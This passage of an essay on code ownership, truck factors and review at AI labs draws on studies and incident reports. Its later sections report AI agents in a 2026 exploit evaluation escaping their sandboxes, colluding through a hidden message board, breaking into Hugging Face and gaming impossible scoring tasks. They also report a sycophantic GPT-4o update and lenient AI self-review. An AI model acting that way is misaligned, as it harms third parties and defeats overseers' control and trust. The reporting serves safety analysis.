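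Lulla and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with their before-and-after comparison of GitHub projects, because each project chose when to name owners and may have been changing in other ways at the time. Researchers can adjust for such influences only if they think of them and can measure them. In *Governing the Commons*, Sundelin, Gonzalez-Huerta and colleagues (2024) drew a diagram of what they believed caused what before they modeled how ten teams introduced duplicated code into eight components, which is good practice because it exposes their assumptions. But their model depends on how well a team knows a component and how much the team cares about it, and a change history doesn't record either of these.

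Random assignment would also account for the unmeasured causes, since chance would spread them roughly evenly between the groups. A company could list its components that have no clear owner and put them in random order. Each quarter, the next group on the list would get a named owner who must approve every change, until every component had one. Managers would choose the owners as usual, so only the starting dates would be random.

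Suppose components with new owners go from 10 defects per 100 changes to 6 in the first quarter, while those still waiting for owners go from 10 to 9. Something else, such as a new testing tool, lowered the rate everywhere by 1, so we can credit ownership with the other 3. To compare the rival views on ownership, the company could give some components an owner who makes every change and others an owner who only approves changes.

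The company should count defects per change as well as per component, because a strict owner may discourage people from changing a component at all, which would reduce its defects without improving anyone's work. It should also record how serious the defects are, how long engineers wait for approval, and how often they bypass the owner or write a workaround elsewhere. It should analyze each component according to its assigned date, even if the owner ignored the job, because owners ignoring the job is one possible result of the rule.

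The main obstacle is the number of components needed. For a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)}{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}$$

components, where μ is a group's average number of defects and σ² is its variance, a measure of how much components differ from one another. Suppose owners would reduce defects from 4 a year to 3. If defects struck all components equally at random, the variances would also be 4 and 3, and each group would need about 55 components. In practice, a few components have most of the bugs. With variances of 20 and 12, each group would need about 250. Comparing every component with its own past would reduce these numbers, but probably not enough for a lab with two dozen filters. A company the size of Microsoft could run the test on ordinary software, and a lab would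 then have to judge how far the result applies to its own code.

A lab could learn something sooner by planting flaws. If reviewers catch 60% of planted flaws in shared components and 75% in owned ones, the same formula gives a required sample of about 150 flaws per group, or ten in each of 15 components. The true number would be somewhat higher, because flaws in the same component often face the same reviewer. Planted flaws would also help with evaluation harnesses, whose real bugs may never be found. A planted flaw could cut off a model's answers halfway, to see whether anyone notices. Somebody outside the teams would have to list every planted flaw and remove them all before the code went into use.

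## What happens when an owner leaves or is deceived

Even a perfect trial of this kind would miss one harm of concentrated ownership. Depending on one person causes problems only when that person leaves or is deceived, and the trial would measure defects while most owners were still in their jobs.

Suppose a single owner prevents one defect a year and has a one-in-six chance of leaving in any given year. If her departure leads to six more defects than a team sharing the work would suffer from losing one member, the company gains nothing on average by relying on her. It is worse off if those defects are also more serious, for example because nobody who remains knows which checks in a safety filter matter.

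### How to calculate a truck factor

The truck factor is an attempt to measure this dependence. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, calculate it from a project's change history in four steps:

1. Score how well each developer knows each file.
2. List the developers with high scores as the file's authors.
3. Remove the developer who is an author of the most files.
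4. Repeat step 3 until more than half of the files have no author left. The number of people removed is the truck factor.

The score for one developer and one file is

$$\text{score} = 3.293 + 1.098\,FA + 0.164\,DL - 0.321\,\ln(1 + AC)$$

*FA* is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, *DL* is the number of changes she has made to it, and *AC* is the number of changes other people have made. The weights come from earlier experiments on other software. Creating a file counts for almost as much as seven later changes.

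Suppose Ana created a file and has made 10 changes to it, and Ben has made 5. Ana scores 5.46 and Ben 3.34. To count as an author, a developer's score must be at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file. Ben's score is 61% of Ana's, so Ana is the sole author, even though Ben made a third of the changes and would be a major contributor under the 5% rule. If Ben had made nine changes, he would also be an author.

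Suppose a project has ten files. Ana is the only author of four, Ben of three, and Cho of one, and Ana and Ben are both authors of the other two. The algorithm removes Ana first because she is an author of six files, more than anyone else.

| Files | Authors at the start | After Ana leaves | After Ben leaves too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ana | None | None |
| 2 | Ana and Ben | Ben | None |
| 3 | Ben | Ben | None |
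| 1 | Cho | Cho | Cho |
| **Files with no author** | **0%** | **40%** | **90%** |

If Ana leaves, 40% of the files have no owner. If Ben leaves too, that rises to 90%, which is more than half, so the truck factor is 2.

That figure doesn't show that eight of the ten files have only one author, so a single departure could orphan any of those eight. If Cho's file is the harness that runs a lab's safety evaluations, the project can lose its most important file without coming near the 50% limit. Avelino and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all files as equally important. *Knowledge Islands* (Cury and Avelino, 2024) describes a tool that reports a separate truck factor for every folder and file, which would flag Cho's file.

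### How many projects depend on one or two people

Avelino and colleagues applied the algorithm to 133 popular GitHub projects. The truck factor was 1 in 45 projects (34%) and 2 in another 42, so about two thirds of the projects depended on one or two people. Linux had the highest, at 57, even after the researchers left out the code for hardware drivers.

The results depend on which files the researchers count. Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Apple computers, had a truck factor of 250 when they included the thousands of short installation recipes that volunteers had contributed, and 2 when they left the recipes out. A lab could overestimate its truck factor in the same way by counting thousands of test prompts from many employees along with the few files that run the tests and score the answers.

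The researchers checked the estimates by asking developers about them in public posts on the projects' GitHub pages, and got usable replies from 62 projects. Of the 58 that gave a clear answer about who the main developers were, 49 (84%) agreed at least partly with the algorithm's list. A smaller share, 30 of 57 (53%), agreed that losing those people would put the project in trouble. Most of those who disagreed thought somebody else would take over.

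A developer who offered to maintain a project called Metrics reported that some issues had gone unresolved for a long time after its main author left. A Homebrew offshoot lost its main author without trouble, and a developer there credited thorough documentation and colleagues who were ready to teach newcomers the rules. PocketHub, a phone app whose only author had been a GitHub employee, was almost inactive. When the researchers asked what would reduce the harm from losing a main author, developers mentioned documentation far more often than anything else.

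### When core developers leave

Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, studied what happens when a project loses every developer in its truck factor. They calculated the truck factor of 1,932 popular GitHub projects for each year of their history, and counted a developer as gone if their last change came at least a year before the project's latest one. By that standard, 315 projects (16%) had lost all their core developers at least once.

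Of those 315 projects, 128 (41%) recovered, meaning that at least one new person learned enough of the code to count as a core developer. In 86% of the recoveries only one person did, so most of the recovered projects again depended heavily on someone new to the role. Nearly two thirds of these new core developers reached that position within a year of the loss.

The researchers emailed the rescuers, and 33 replied. About half said they had stepped in because they were using the software themselves. Their most common difficulty was lack of time, followed by getting permission to change the project's main copy, since the people who could grant it had stopped responding. A lab's evaluation harness has no outside users who would rescue it for their own sake, so a manager has to notice that it needs a new owner. The lab should also make sure more than one person can grant access to the harness.

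In a much larger replication, *Myth*, Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) applied the same algorithm to 36,464 projects with at least 20 stars and 10 contributors and found worse outcomes. Almost 90% had lost their whole core team at least once, and only 27% of those found a new core developer. The paper's title calls it a myth that losing core developers is a critical issue, but its results suggest that the loss is common and that most projects never recover from it.

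The two studies differ so much partly because the newer one includes many small projects. It may also define departure more loosely. Nourry and colleagues describe a rule that treats a developer as having left after a year without changes, which would include the sole author of a small tool that was finished and needed no more work. The 2019 rule would not count that author, because nobody else had changed the tool since. Projects that recovered were younger than the others in the 2019 study and older in the 2024 study, so age is a poor guide to how well a project will cope.

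Neither survival rate applies directly to a company, because a lab can order an engineer to take over a filter. Two developers who replied to the 2019 survey thought company backing made the risk much smaller. The new engineer still needs time to learn the code, and the filter may be poorly maintained in the meantime.

### Knowledge that commit records miss

Jabrayilzade, Evtikhiev and colleagues (2022), in *Bus Factor In Practice*, interviewed twelve engineers at JetBrains and elsewhere. Eight had been through the revival of a project that nobody on the team still understood. One recovery took up to six person-months, and in two cases the team had to rewrite parts of the system from scratch. Asking former owners was of limited help, because they tended to answer in general terms when their successors needed details.

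The researchers also surveyed 269 engineers about how people come to know a project. Commits ranked first, followed by code reviews, discussions of reported problems, writing tests and writing documentation. Meetings ranked lower but still counted. A truck factor based only on commits ignores the other sources. Dana, who reviewed far more than she wrote, would not be counted, although her departure might hurt the project more than Ben's.

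Owners also forget code over time, according to three quarters of the engineers. Their median estimate was that a person's knowledge of a file halves in four months, though individual estimates varied widely. The 2016 algorithm does not account for forgetting, and some developers in its survey complained that it still listed founders who had stopped contributing. A safety filter could therefore look safer than it is because the algorithm still counts its author, who now works on another product.

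The 50% limit is probably too high as well. Most of the engineers thought a project would be in trouble even if fewer than 20% of its files lost everyone who knew them. With a 20% limit, the ten-file project would be in trouble as soon as Ana left, so its truck factor would be 1.

Jabrayilzade and colleagues improved the 2016 algorithm by giving credit for reviews and meetings and letting knowledge fade. On 13 JetBrains projects, the new version's estimates differed from the engineers' own by an average of 5.46 people, a small improvement on the original's large error of 5.80. In seven of the eight projects for which engineers had named the key people, the two methods picked the same people, largely because the review records were incomplete. For a team of six, asking each member who could fix the filter tonight would probably be more accurate than either method. Several interviewees said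 small teams already know the answer. They also warned that publishing a list of key people could make those on it feel irreplaceable and the others feel undervalued.

### A maintainer under pressure: xz Utils

In an open-source project, an overworked owner may hand control to a stranger who offers to help. This happened to xz Utils, a free file-compression program included in many versions of Linux. Lasse Collin had designed its file format in the 2000s with some help and later maintained the program largely alone. The software engineer Russ Cox reconstructed the episode from public emails and code records in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

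In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless improvement to the project, and more followed. The next spring, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens began to complain that Collin was too slow. Collin apologized and wrote that his "resources are too limited". When Kumar said Collin had lost interest, Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited his ability to care for the project, and that it was an unpaid hobby. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand the project over. The complaints probably came from fake accounts, since many of the email addresses appear nowhere else online.

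Tan was already giving Collin useful help, and by the end of 2022 Tan could add code to the project directly. In March 2023, Tan published a release for the first time and arranged for Google's automatic testing service to send Tan its bug reports. In February 2024, Tan hid code in test files and in the release package, where a reviewer reading ordinary changes was unlikely to notice it. The code would have let an attacker run commands on many Linux computers without logging in.

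Andres Freund, a software developer outside the project, found the backdoor about five weeks later. He had noticed that logins on his test systems were using too much processing power and that a checking tool was reporting odd errors. With the altered release, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) wrote that he was neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer. He added that few Linux distributions had adopted the bad versions yet, and that most of those had put them only in pre-release systems. He did not report the problem to the project because somebody there seemed to be responsible for it. Under a rule that sends every problem to the component's owner, his report could have gone to the attacker.

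This case gives some support to every side of the ownership debate. The takeover was possible because the project depended on one exhausted maintainer. A stranger with different habits found the flaw, as Raymond's argument about variety among users would predict, but Freund was also lucky to notice a half-second delay. Simply adding a second maintainer would not have solved the problem, because Collin did that and the new maintainer, Tan, was the attacker. Sagan's extra guards pose the same risk. A truck factor that counted maintainers would have improved when Tan joined, even though the danger had grown.

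Collin writes in *xz backdoor* that Tan had access only to what the project hosted on GitHub, while Collin alone controlled its main website and his own copy of the code. He moved the project back to his website and published clean releases at the end of May 2024. Tukaani, the project's home page, still describes the work as mostly one person's, with Sam James, a developer of the Gentoo version of Linux, as a supporting maintainer.

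Officials at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, concluded that security should not be a burden on individual maintainers and that companies using their software should contribute money or developers' time, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Lawfare quotes a warning to other projects about friendly but persistent strangers who seek control and about endorsements from unknown accounts.

A lab's employees are not anonymous volunteers, so an outsider would find it harder to gain control in this way. But a filter's owner who is months behind on reviews has the same reason Collin had to give approval rights to whoever has been helpful. The lab could have a separate reviewer approve any such grant. Part of Tan's attack was only in the release package, so the lab should also check that the filter running in its product matches the version reviewers approved.

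### Departures from safety teams at AI labs

The best-known departures of safety staff from an AI lab have been at OpenAI. In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led its Superalignment team, resigned within hours of each other. OpenAI had created the team ten months earlier to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team, said it would spread the work across its research groups, and put co-founder John Schulman in charge of alignment research. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival lab, that month, and Schulman followed in August.

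These departures show a weakness in any truck factor, which measures how many people a project can lose but not how likely they are to leave together. Suppose two people know a component well and each has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. If they decide independently, both leave in the same year about 1% of the time. If half of each person's risk comes from a shared cause, such as a dispute over the company's priorities, that chance rises to about 5% under the common-cause formula. A deputy for each safety component is therefore worth having, but helps less if the deputy would resign for the same reasons as the owner.

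In October 2024, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on its readiness for more powerful AI, also left, and the company moved the AGI Readiness team's members to other teams.

OpenAI reorganized its safety work again in 2026. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Wired report, Johannes Heidecke left in July after two years as head of safety systems, a job that included the company's evaluations of dangerous abilities. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems.

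The Financial Times reported in August that at the end of July OpenAI had closed its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain, whom it now called its head of safety. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that both sides agree senior staff within existing teams are responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Nobody appears to have lost their job.

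For a single area, the new arrangement could be an improvement. An evaluation of whether a model helps with bioweapons has a clear owner, and if the same people still run it, they have kept their knowledge. But Constantin argues that no single team now has the whole picture. That matters for risks that cross areas, such as a model hacking into a biology laboratory's equipment. Each area's owner could consider such a risk the other's problem unless Jain, or somebody working for Jain, watches for these cases.

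Glaese is responsible for both research and safety, so a safety team that objects to a model is objecting to work its own vice president oversees. Safety staff who report to the same person as the researchers may hear about problems earlier and have more influence on the research, but they are less clearly independent as reviewers than if they reported to somebody with no stake in the model.

At least two experienced alignment researchers left OpenAI for Anthropic, so their knowledge of the field was not lost. Their knowledge of OpenAI's own code and tests was harder to replace. A lab can check whether it has kept that kind of knowledge by asking an evaluation's new owners to repeat an old run on the same model, without help from the people who built the evaluation, and comparing the results.

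## Ownership when AI writes and reviews the code

Ownership shares and truck factors assume that people learn a component by changing it, but models now make many of the changes at the leading AI labs. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but that about 88% of changes still needed a human to steer the work or contribute to it. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the AI-written share of new code across Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and 75% in 2026, with human developers reviewing the results.

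Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a higher share, with its model Claude writing more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how long AI agents worked, but not the share of code they wrote. By mid-August, agents in the research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor. Over the previous six months, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

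### Who owns a change that an agent wrote?

Return to Ana's component, with its 100 changes. Suppose that Farid, a product engineer who has never worked on it, spends a week directing a coding agent and merges 30 more under his own name. His ownership share is

$$\frac{30}{100 + 30} \approx 23\%$$

Farid is now a major contributor, ahead of Ben, who has 15%. Chen, who wrote six changes by hand and remembers the reasons for them, drops from 6% to 4.6% and becomes a minor contributor. Farid may know no more about the component than the person who fixed a typo, but under the formula he now counts as one of the people who know it best.

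Recording the agent as the author doesn't help. Suppose the next release has 200 changes, of which the agent writes 160. Farid directs 90 of those, Ben 40 and Ana 30. People write the other 40 by hand: Ana 30, Ben 8 and Chen 2. The owner is the agent if it gets credit for the changes it writes, Farid if the person directing it gets the credit, and Ana if only handwritten changes count.

| Who gets credit for the agent's changes | Top contributor | Top share | Major contributors |
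|---|---|---|---|
| The person who directed it | Farid | 45% | Farid, Ana, Ben |
| The agent | The agent | 80% | The agent, Ana |
| Nobody (count only handwritten changes) | Ana | 75% | Ana, Ben, Chen |

The second method makes ownership of the component look stronger than ever, although its top contributor can't be held accountable for it. The third identifies the person who probably knows the code best, but only because it ignores four fifths of the work.

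Truck factors have the same problem. In the algorithm that Avelino and colleagues used, whoever creates a file counts as its author if nobody else changes it. If an agent generates a file under Farid's name and nobody reads it, the algorithm still counts Farid as someone who knows it.

Credit for reviewing is more reliable as long as people do the reviewing. But if an AI reviewer comments on every change, a method that assigns credit in proportion to the number of comments will count it as the main reviewer of every component.

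These distortions could become common, because agents let people work on code they would once have left alone. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* found that engineering or coding made up over a quarter of the work that staff in business functions did with Codex, its coding agent. At Anthropic, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. A commit record that credited all 800 fixes to the engineer would be very weak evidence of which parts of the code he or she could now repair unaided.

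Developers may also start asking agents the questions they used to ask the owner. Bird and colleagues valued owners partly because other developers could ask them questions. In 2026, attendance fell at the office hours that several OpenAI teams held to help researchers troubleshoot experiments, and one team stopped holding them. If the agents' answers are good, this saves everyone time, but the owner of an evaluation harness used to learn from those questions who was about to change it and what they had misunderstood.

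### Do people understand the code they merge?

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 52 mostly junior software engineers completed small tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant for the tasks, and everyone then took a quiz without one. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, with the largest gap on debugging questions. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

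People who asked the assistant to explain things did much better on the quiz than those who simply had it write the code. The trial was small, and it tested what people learned about an unfamiliar library in under an hour. An experienced owner who directs an agent through her own component starts with knowledge that these engineers lacked, but Farid's position is much closer to that of the engineers.

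One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." That is one person's remark, but it fits the trial's result on debugging. A safety filter most needs an owner when things break, but someone who can ship code with an agent's help may still be unable to work out what went wrong when the agent can't.

Steering an agent probably teaches people something, since an engineer who steps in twice during a long task must have understood enough to see that it was going wrong. But at Anthropic, the rate at which staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude has fallen steadily for a year. Fewer corrections mean better code, but they also give engineers less practice at making the corrections that are still needed.

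### What happens to AI-written changes in review

AI-written changes are becoming more common in open-source software. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) searched a million repositories for proposed changes that named an agent as co-author. The share of such changes rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026, while the proportion that projects rejected fell. The count misses changes whose authors did not credit the agent.

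Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, examined 567 changes that developers had made with Claude Code across 157 projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of the changes and merged 54.9% of the accepted ones without modification. The changes came from much weaker models than today's. Projects seem to be more careful where security is involved. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, studied 1,293 security-related changes by agents and found that they were less likely to be merged than the agents' other changes and took longer to review. Rejection was more closely related to how complex and wordy a change was than to its security topic. A short change that loosens a filter would not stand out as complex or wordy.

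Acceptance is a weak measure of quality because it depends on how closely the reviewer looked. Evidence on defects is scarcer. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, ran it on 470 open-source changes in 2025 and reported 10.83 issues per change for those with an AI co-author, against 6.45 for the rest. But these are issues the company's own product flagged, not confirmed bugs. Many Anthropic staff believe that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026, so even a sound comparison from 2025 would now be out of date.

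There is better evidence that review has become the bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million work events at 718 firms. Because firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, it could compare changes at firms that had adopted them with changes over the same months at firms that had not. Agents increased the amount of code people produced, but reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to more revisions, and only part of the gain reached finished software. A French news article that appears to describe the same study, *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, reports that review time rose 49% and requests for review nearly doubled. Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google, recalls learning that review is the bottleneck from an enormous code change of her own.

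Suppose an engineer at a lab merged 100 lines of code a day in 2024. A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour, the speed above which McIntosh and colleagues counted an approval as hasty, would have needed half an hour to read them. Eight times as much code would take four hours. Few reviewers have that much time each day for one colleague's work, so they will read faster, read less or hand the reading to a model.

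### How good are AI reviewers?

Anthropic has handed part of code review to Claude, which checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic estimated that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. That is a substantial gain, because these bugs had all got past the company's earlier checks, but about two thirds would still have reached users. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless changes the reviewer would have flagged, which affects whether engineers keep reading its comments.

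The gain from AI review depends on how carefully people keep reviewing. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that a careful person misses 300 of 1,000 flawed changes. If the AI catches a third of whatever people miss, 200 get through. If the person starts to rely on the AI and misses 500, about 333 get through, which is more than the 300 a careful person would miss without AI. On these assumptions, AI review helps only while the person misses fewer than 45% of the flawed changes.

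The one-third figure may also be too high for the code Anthropic writes now. Human engineers made the mistakes that Claude is credited with catching in the analysis. When Claude reviews Claude's code, the writer and the reviewer may have learned the same wrong rule, which is a common-cause failure.

A model may also judge its own recent work more leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models judge actions from four sets of coding and tool-use tasks. Models more often failed to report risky or incorrect actions when those actions appeared earlier in the conversation as their own than when a user presented the same actions in a new conversation. Just telling a model that an action was its own did not produce the bias. A lab can therefore avoid much of the problem by starting every review in a new session, but that does not address errors that all copies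 of the model share.

Some of the labs' evidence about AI coding has a related weakness. Anthropic found that Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks, but the judge was also Claude. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, had recent models try to match the gains from a new training technique invented by human researchers. The best attempt achieved 15% of those gains, and the article's subtitle warns that AI "will claim otherwise". Anyone deciding whether to trust an agent's account of its own work needs another way to check it.

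### Does a named owner matter more or less?

On one reading, named ownership matters more when AI writes and reviews the code, because there may no longer be anyone who has thought through it line by line. If minor contributors were risky because they didn't know the code well, agents can add to that risk by producing large amounts of code that nobody knows well, so someone has to be responsible for maintaining an understanding of the component. Much of what an owner knows was never written down, so a model can't find it by reading the code.

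AI may instead reduce the need for dedicated owners, because an AI reviewer can read every change in full, at any hour, along with all the code it affects. A model that searched the whole codebase could have warned the engineer who raised the risk threshold that the poison filter also used it, regardless of who owned the filter. Anthropic attributes the success of the 800 fixes partly to the fact that people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar context in mind. If agents can learn a component on demand, a newcomer with an agent may make safer changes than a distracted owner without one.

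The second reading is stronger for flaws visible in the code, and will get stronger as models improve, but it is weaker for decisions that depend on purpose. For example, whether a medical product should be exempt from a filter is a judgment about risk, and a reviewer won't settle it by checking whether the code does what its author wanted.

A lab could test how much the owner still adds by planting the same flaws in human-written and AI-written changes. It would send each change separately to a new session of the model that writes the code, a model from another company, and the named owner, then count the flaws that only the owner finds. If that count is close to zero, the owner's time is better spent elsewhere. If the first model does much worse than the second on AI-written code, it has the same blind spot when writing and reviewing, and the lab should change its reviewer.

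It could also ask engineers, without AI help, to predict what a small edit to the code they have just merged would do. If changes by engineers who predict badly cause no more bugs than changes by those who predict well, understanding matters less than the first reading implies. All of this requires records that show who directed the agent, which model wrote the change, and whether a person or an agent approved it. Bashi AI's records don't distinguish approval by a person from approval by an agent.

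A randomized trial would be easier here than for ownership in general, because labs now merge so many changes. A lab could require the named owner's approval for a random half of AI-written changes and let any engineer, helped by an AI reviewer, approve the rest. If owner approval cut the share of changes that engineers later undo from 4% to 3%, the trial would need about 5,300 changes in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and somewhat more because changes to the same component resemble one another. This trial would measure only the effect of the owner's approval. Owners who see only half of the changes lose track of their components, so the lab would have to randomize whole components to measure the effect of the owner's knowledge.

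## What failures at AI developers show about ownership

Until a lab runs such a trial, the most direct evidence about ownership at AI developers comes from their failures. Four failures, and one case in which a check worked, have public accounts detailed enough to compare. For each, we can ask who could change the component, who had to approve the change, who was watching for trouble, and whether the account names an owner.

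### An edit that bypassed review

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions on the social network X. In May 2025, it began adding claims about "white genocide" in South Africa to replies on unrelated subjects. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's system prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, instructing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company had a process for reviewing prompt changes, but whoever made the change bypassed it.

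xAI promised more checks so that employees couldn't edit the prompt without review, which implies that some of them could before. The Decoder (2025) noted that the company had also blamed an unauthorized edit for an episode in February. Any controls that xAI tightened after the first episode did not prevent the second.

Automated systems were monitoring Grok's answers, and xAI said it would add a 24-hour team to handle what they missed. Users easily noticed this fault because the replies were out of place. An edit that made Grok slightly more willing to answer dangerous questions might have lasted much longer.

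xAI named nobody and did not explain how the editor got past review. Grok told one user that a "rogue employee" was to blame, but a chatbot's reply is not evidence of what happened inside the company. The missing detail matters for the ownership debate. If the editor rarely worked on the prompt, a rule reserving edits for its main author might have prevented the incident. If the editor was the main author, that rule would have made the edit easier.

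The company also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub so that anyone could comment on changes. This is a version of Raymond's argument for many eyes, but it has the same weakness that the xz attacker exploited. Somebody who can bypass review may also be able to change the running prompt without changing the published copy.

Two months later, xAI itself chose to change the prompt. The new instructions told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, and users accused the chatbot of leaning to the right, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. Rules about who may edit a prompt can keep out unauthorized editors, but they don't protect against bad decisions by the people in charge.

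### A fault that no release test measured

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

The update combined several changes to the model's training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The engineer who weakened the poison filter while adjusting her medical product made the same kind of mistake. In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention anyone whose job was to watch the balance between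 the rewards.

Before the release, the usual tests of the model's behavior and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy and had no release test that measured it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI launched the update because users in the trial liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

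The trial was a poor way to detect sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as tailoring answers to exploit the quirks of human evaluators instead of improving the answers. A trial that counts which answers people prefer will favor a sycophantic model. The new reward also came from users' approval, so part of the training and one of the main tests shared this weakness. Such common-cause failures make extra reviewers less useful than they appear. The expert testers relied on their own judgment instead of users' ratings, but OpenAI gave their doubts too little weight.

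OpenAI's staff monitored the update after launch and noticed the problem within two days. They changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The company's account uses "we" throughout and names no person or team as responsible for the model's behavior or for the decision to launch.

OpenAI's release process had tests that could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company used its tests for deception and false statements more to track progress than to block releases. It promised to change this and to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression.

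### Warnings that stayed with separate teams

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It ran the test without some of the safeguards that its customers' models have, to measure the models' full ability. Each agent ran in an isolated virtual computer, but the agents found ways to reach the internet and exchange messages through an internal service that supplied their software packages. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

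Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI's staff had several earlier chances to stop this. The table summarizes the timeline in OpenAI's technical report.

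| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission | The significance never reached the leaders who handled the July incident |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
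| July 4–7 | The package service failed, and responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it | They rebuilt the service and closed the known weakness, and the tests resumed |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | Another security alert | Responders stopped the test and connected it to the break-in |

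Responders had traced the June alert to the message board eight days before OpenAI opened the July incident. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know in July that the board existed or why it mattered. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the board, and the agents had set up a new one by July 8. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response. Neither account explains why the responders' finding didn't reach those leaders.

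Each group seems to have handled its own part of the problem. The people running the evaluation wanted a measurement, and the responders closed a security hole. Neither seems to have been responsible for finding out why agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were cooperating. OpenAI concedes that such behavior doesn't always fit its categories of safety and security incidents and may need experts from several teams. It has promised to clarify who owns the response and who may pause a test or approve its restart, so these responsibilities were probably unclear in July.

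OpenAI had also focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning on employees' use of coding agents instead of on research tests, where it was needed. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI has used the records of this incident to improve its detection of similar behavior. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that when the agents later got into OpenAI's own systems, the secrets they could read included credentials for sensors belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. A separate monitor is less independent if the systems it watches can access its credentials.

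An ordinary defect in the evaluation also contributed to the incident. METR found that some tasks were impossible, and that agents given those tasks were looking for a way to trick the scoring. A scoring error produces a wrong result, but these badly designed tasks also gave the agents a reason to misbehave. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Someone responsible for the task set could have noticed the unsolved tasks and investigated before giving the agents so much time and computing power.

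We don't know who wrote the instructions that the agents received. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left the instructions out of its report and did not reply to questions about them.

### A test that two organizations shared

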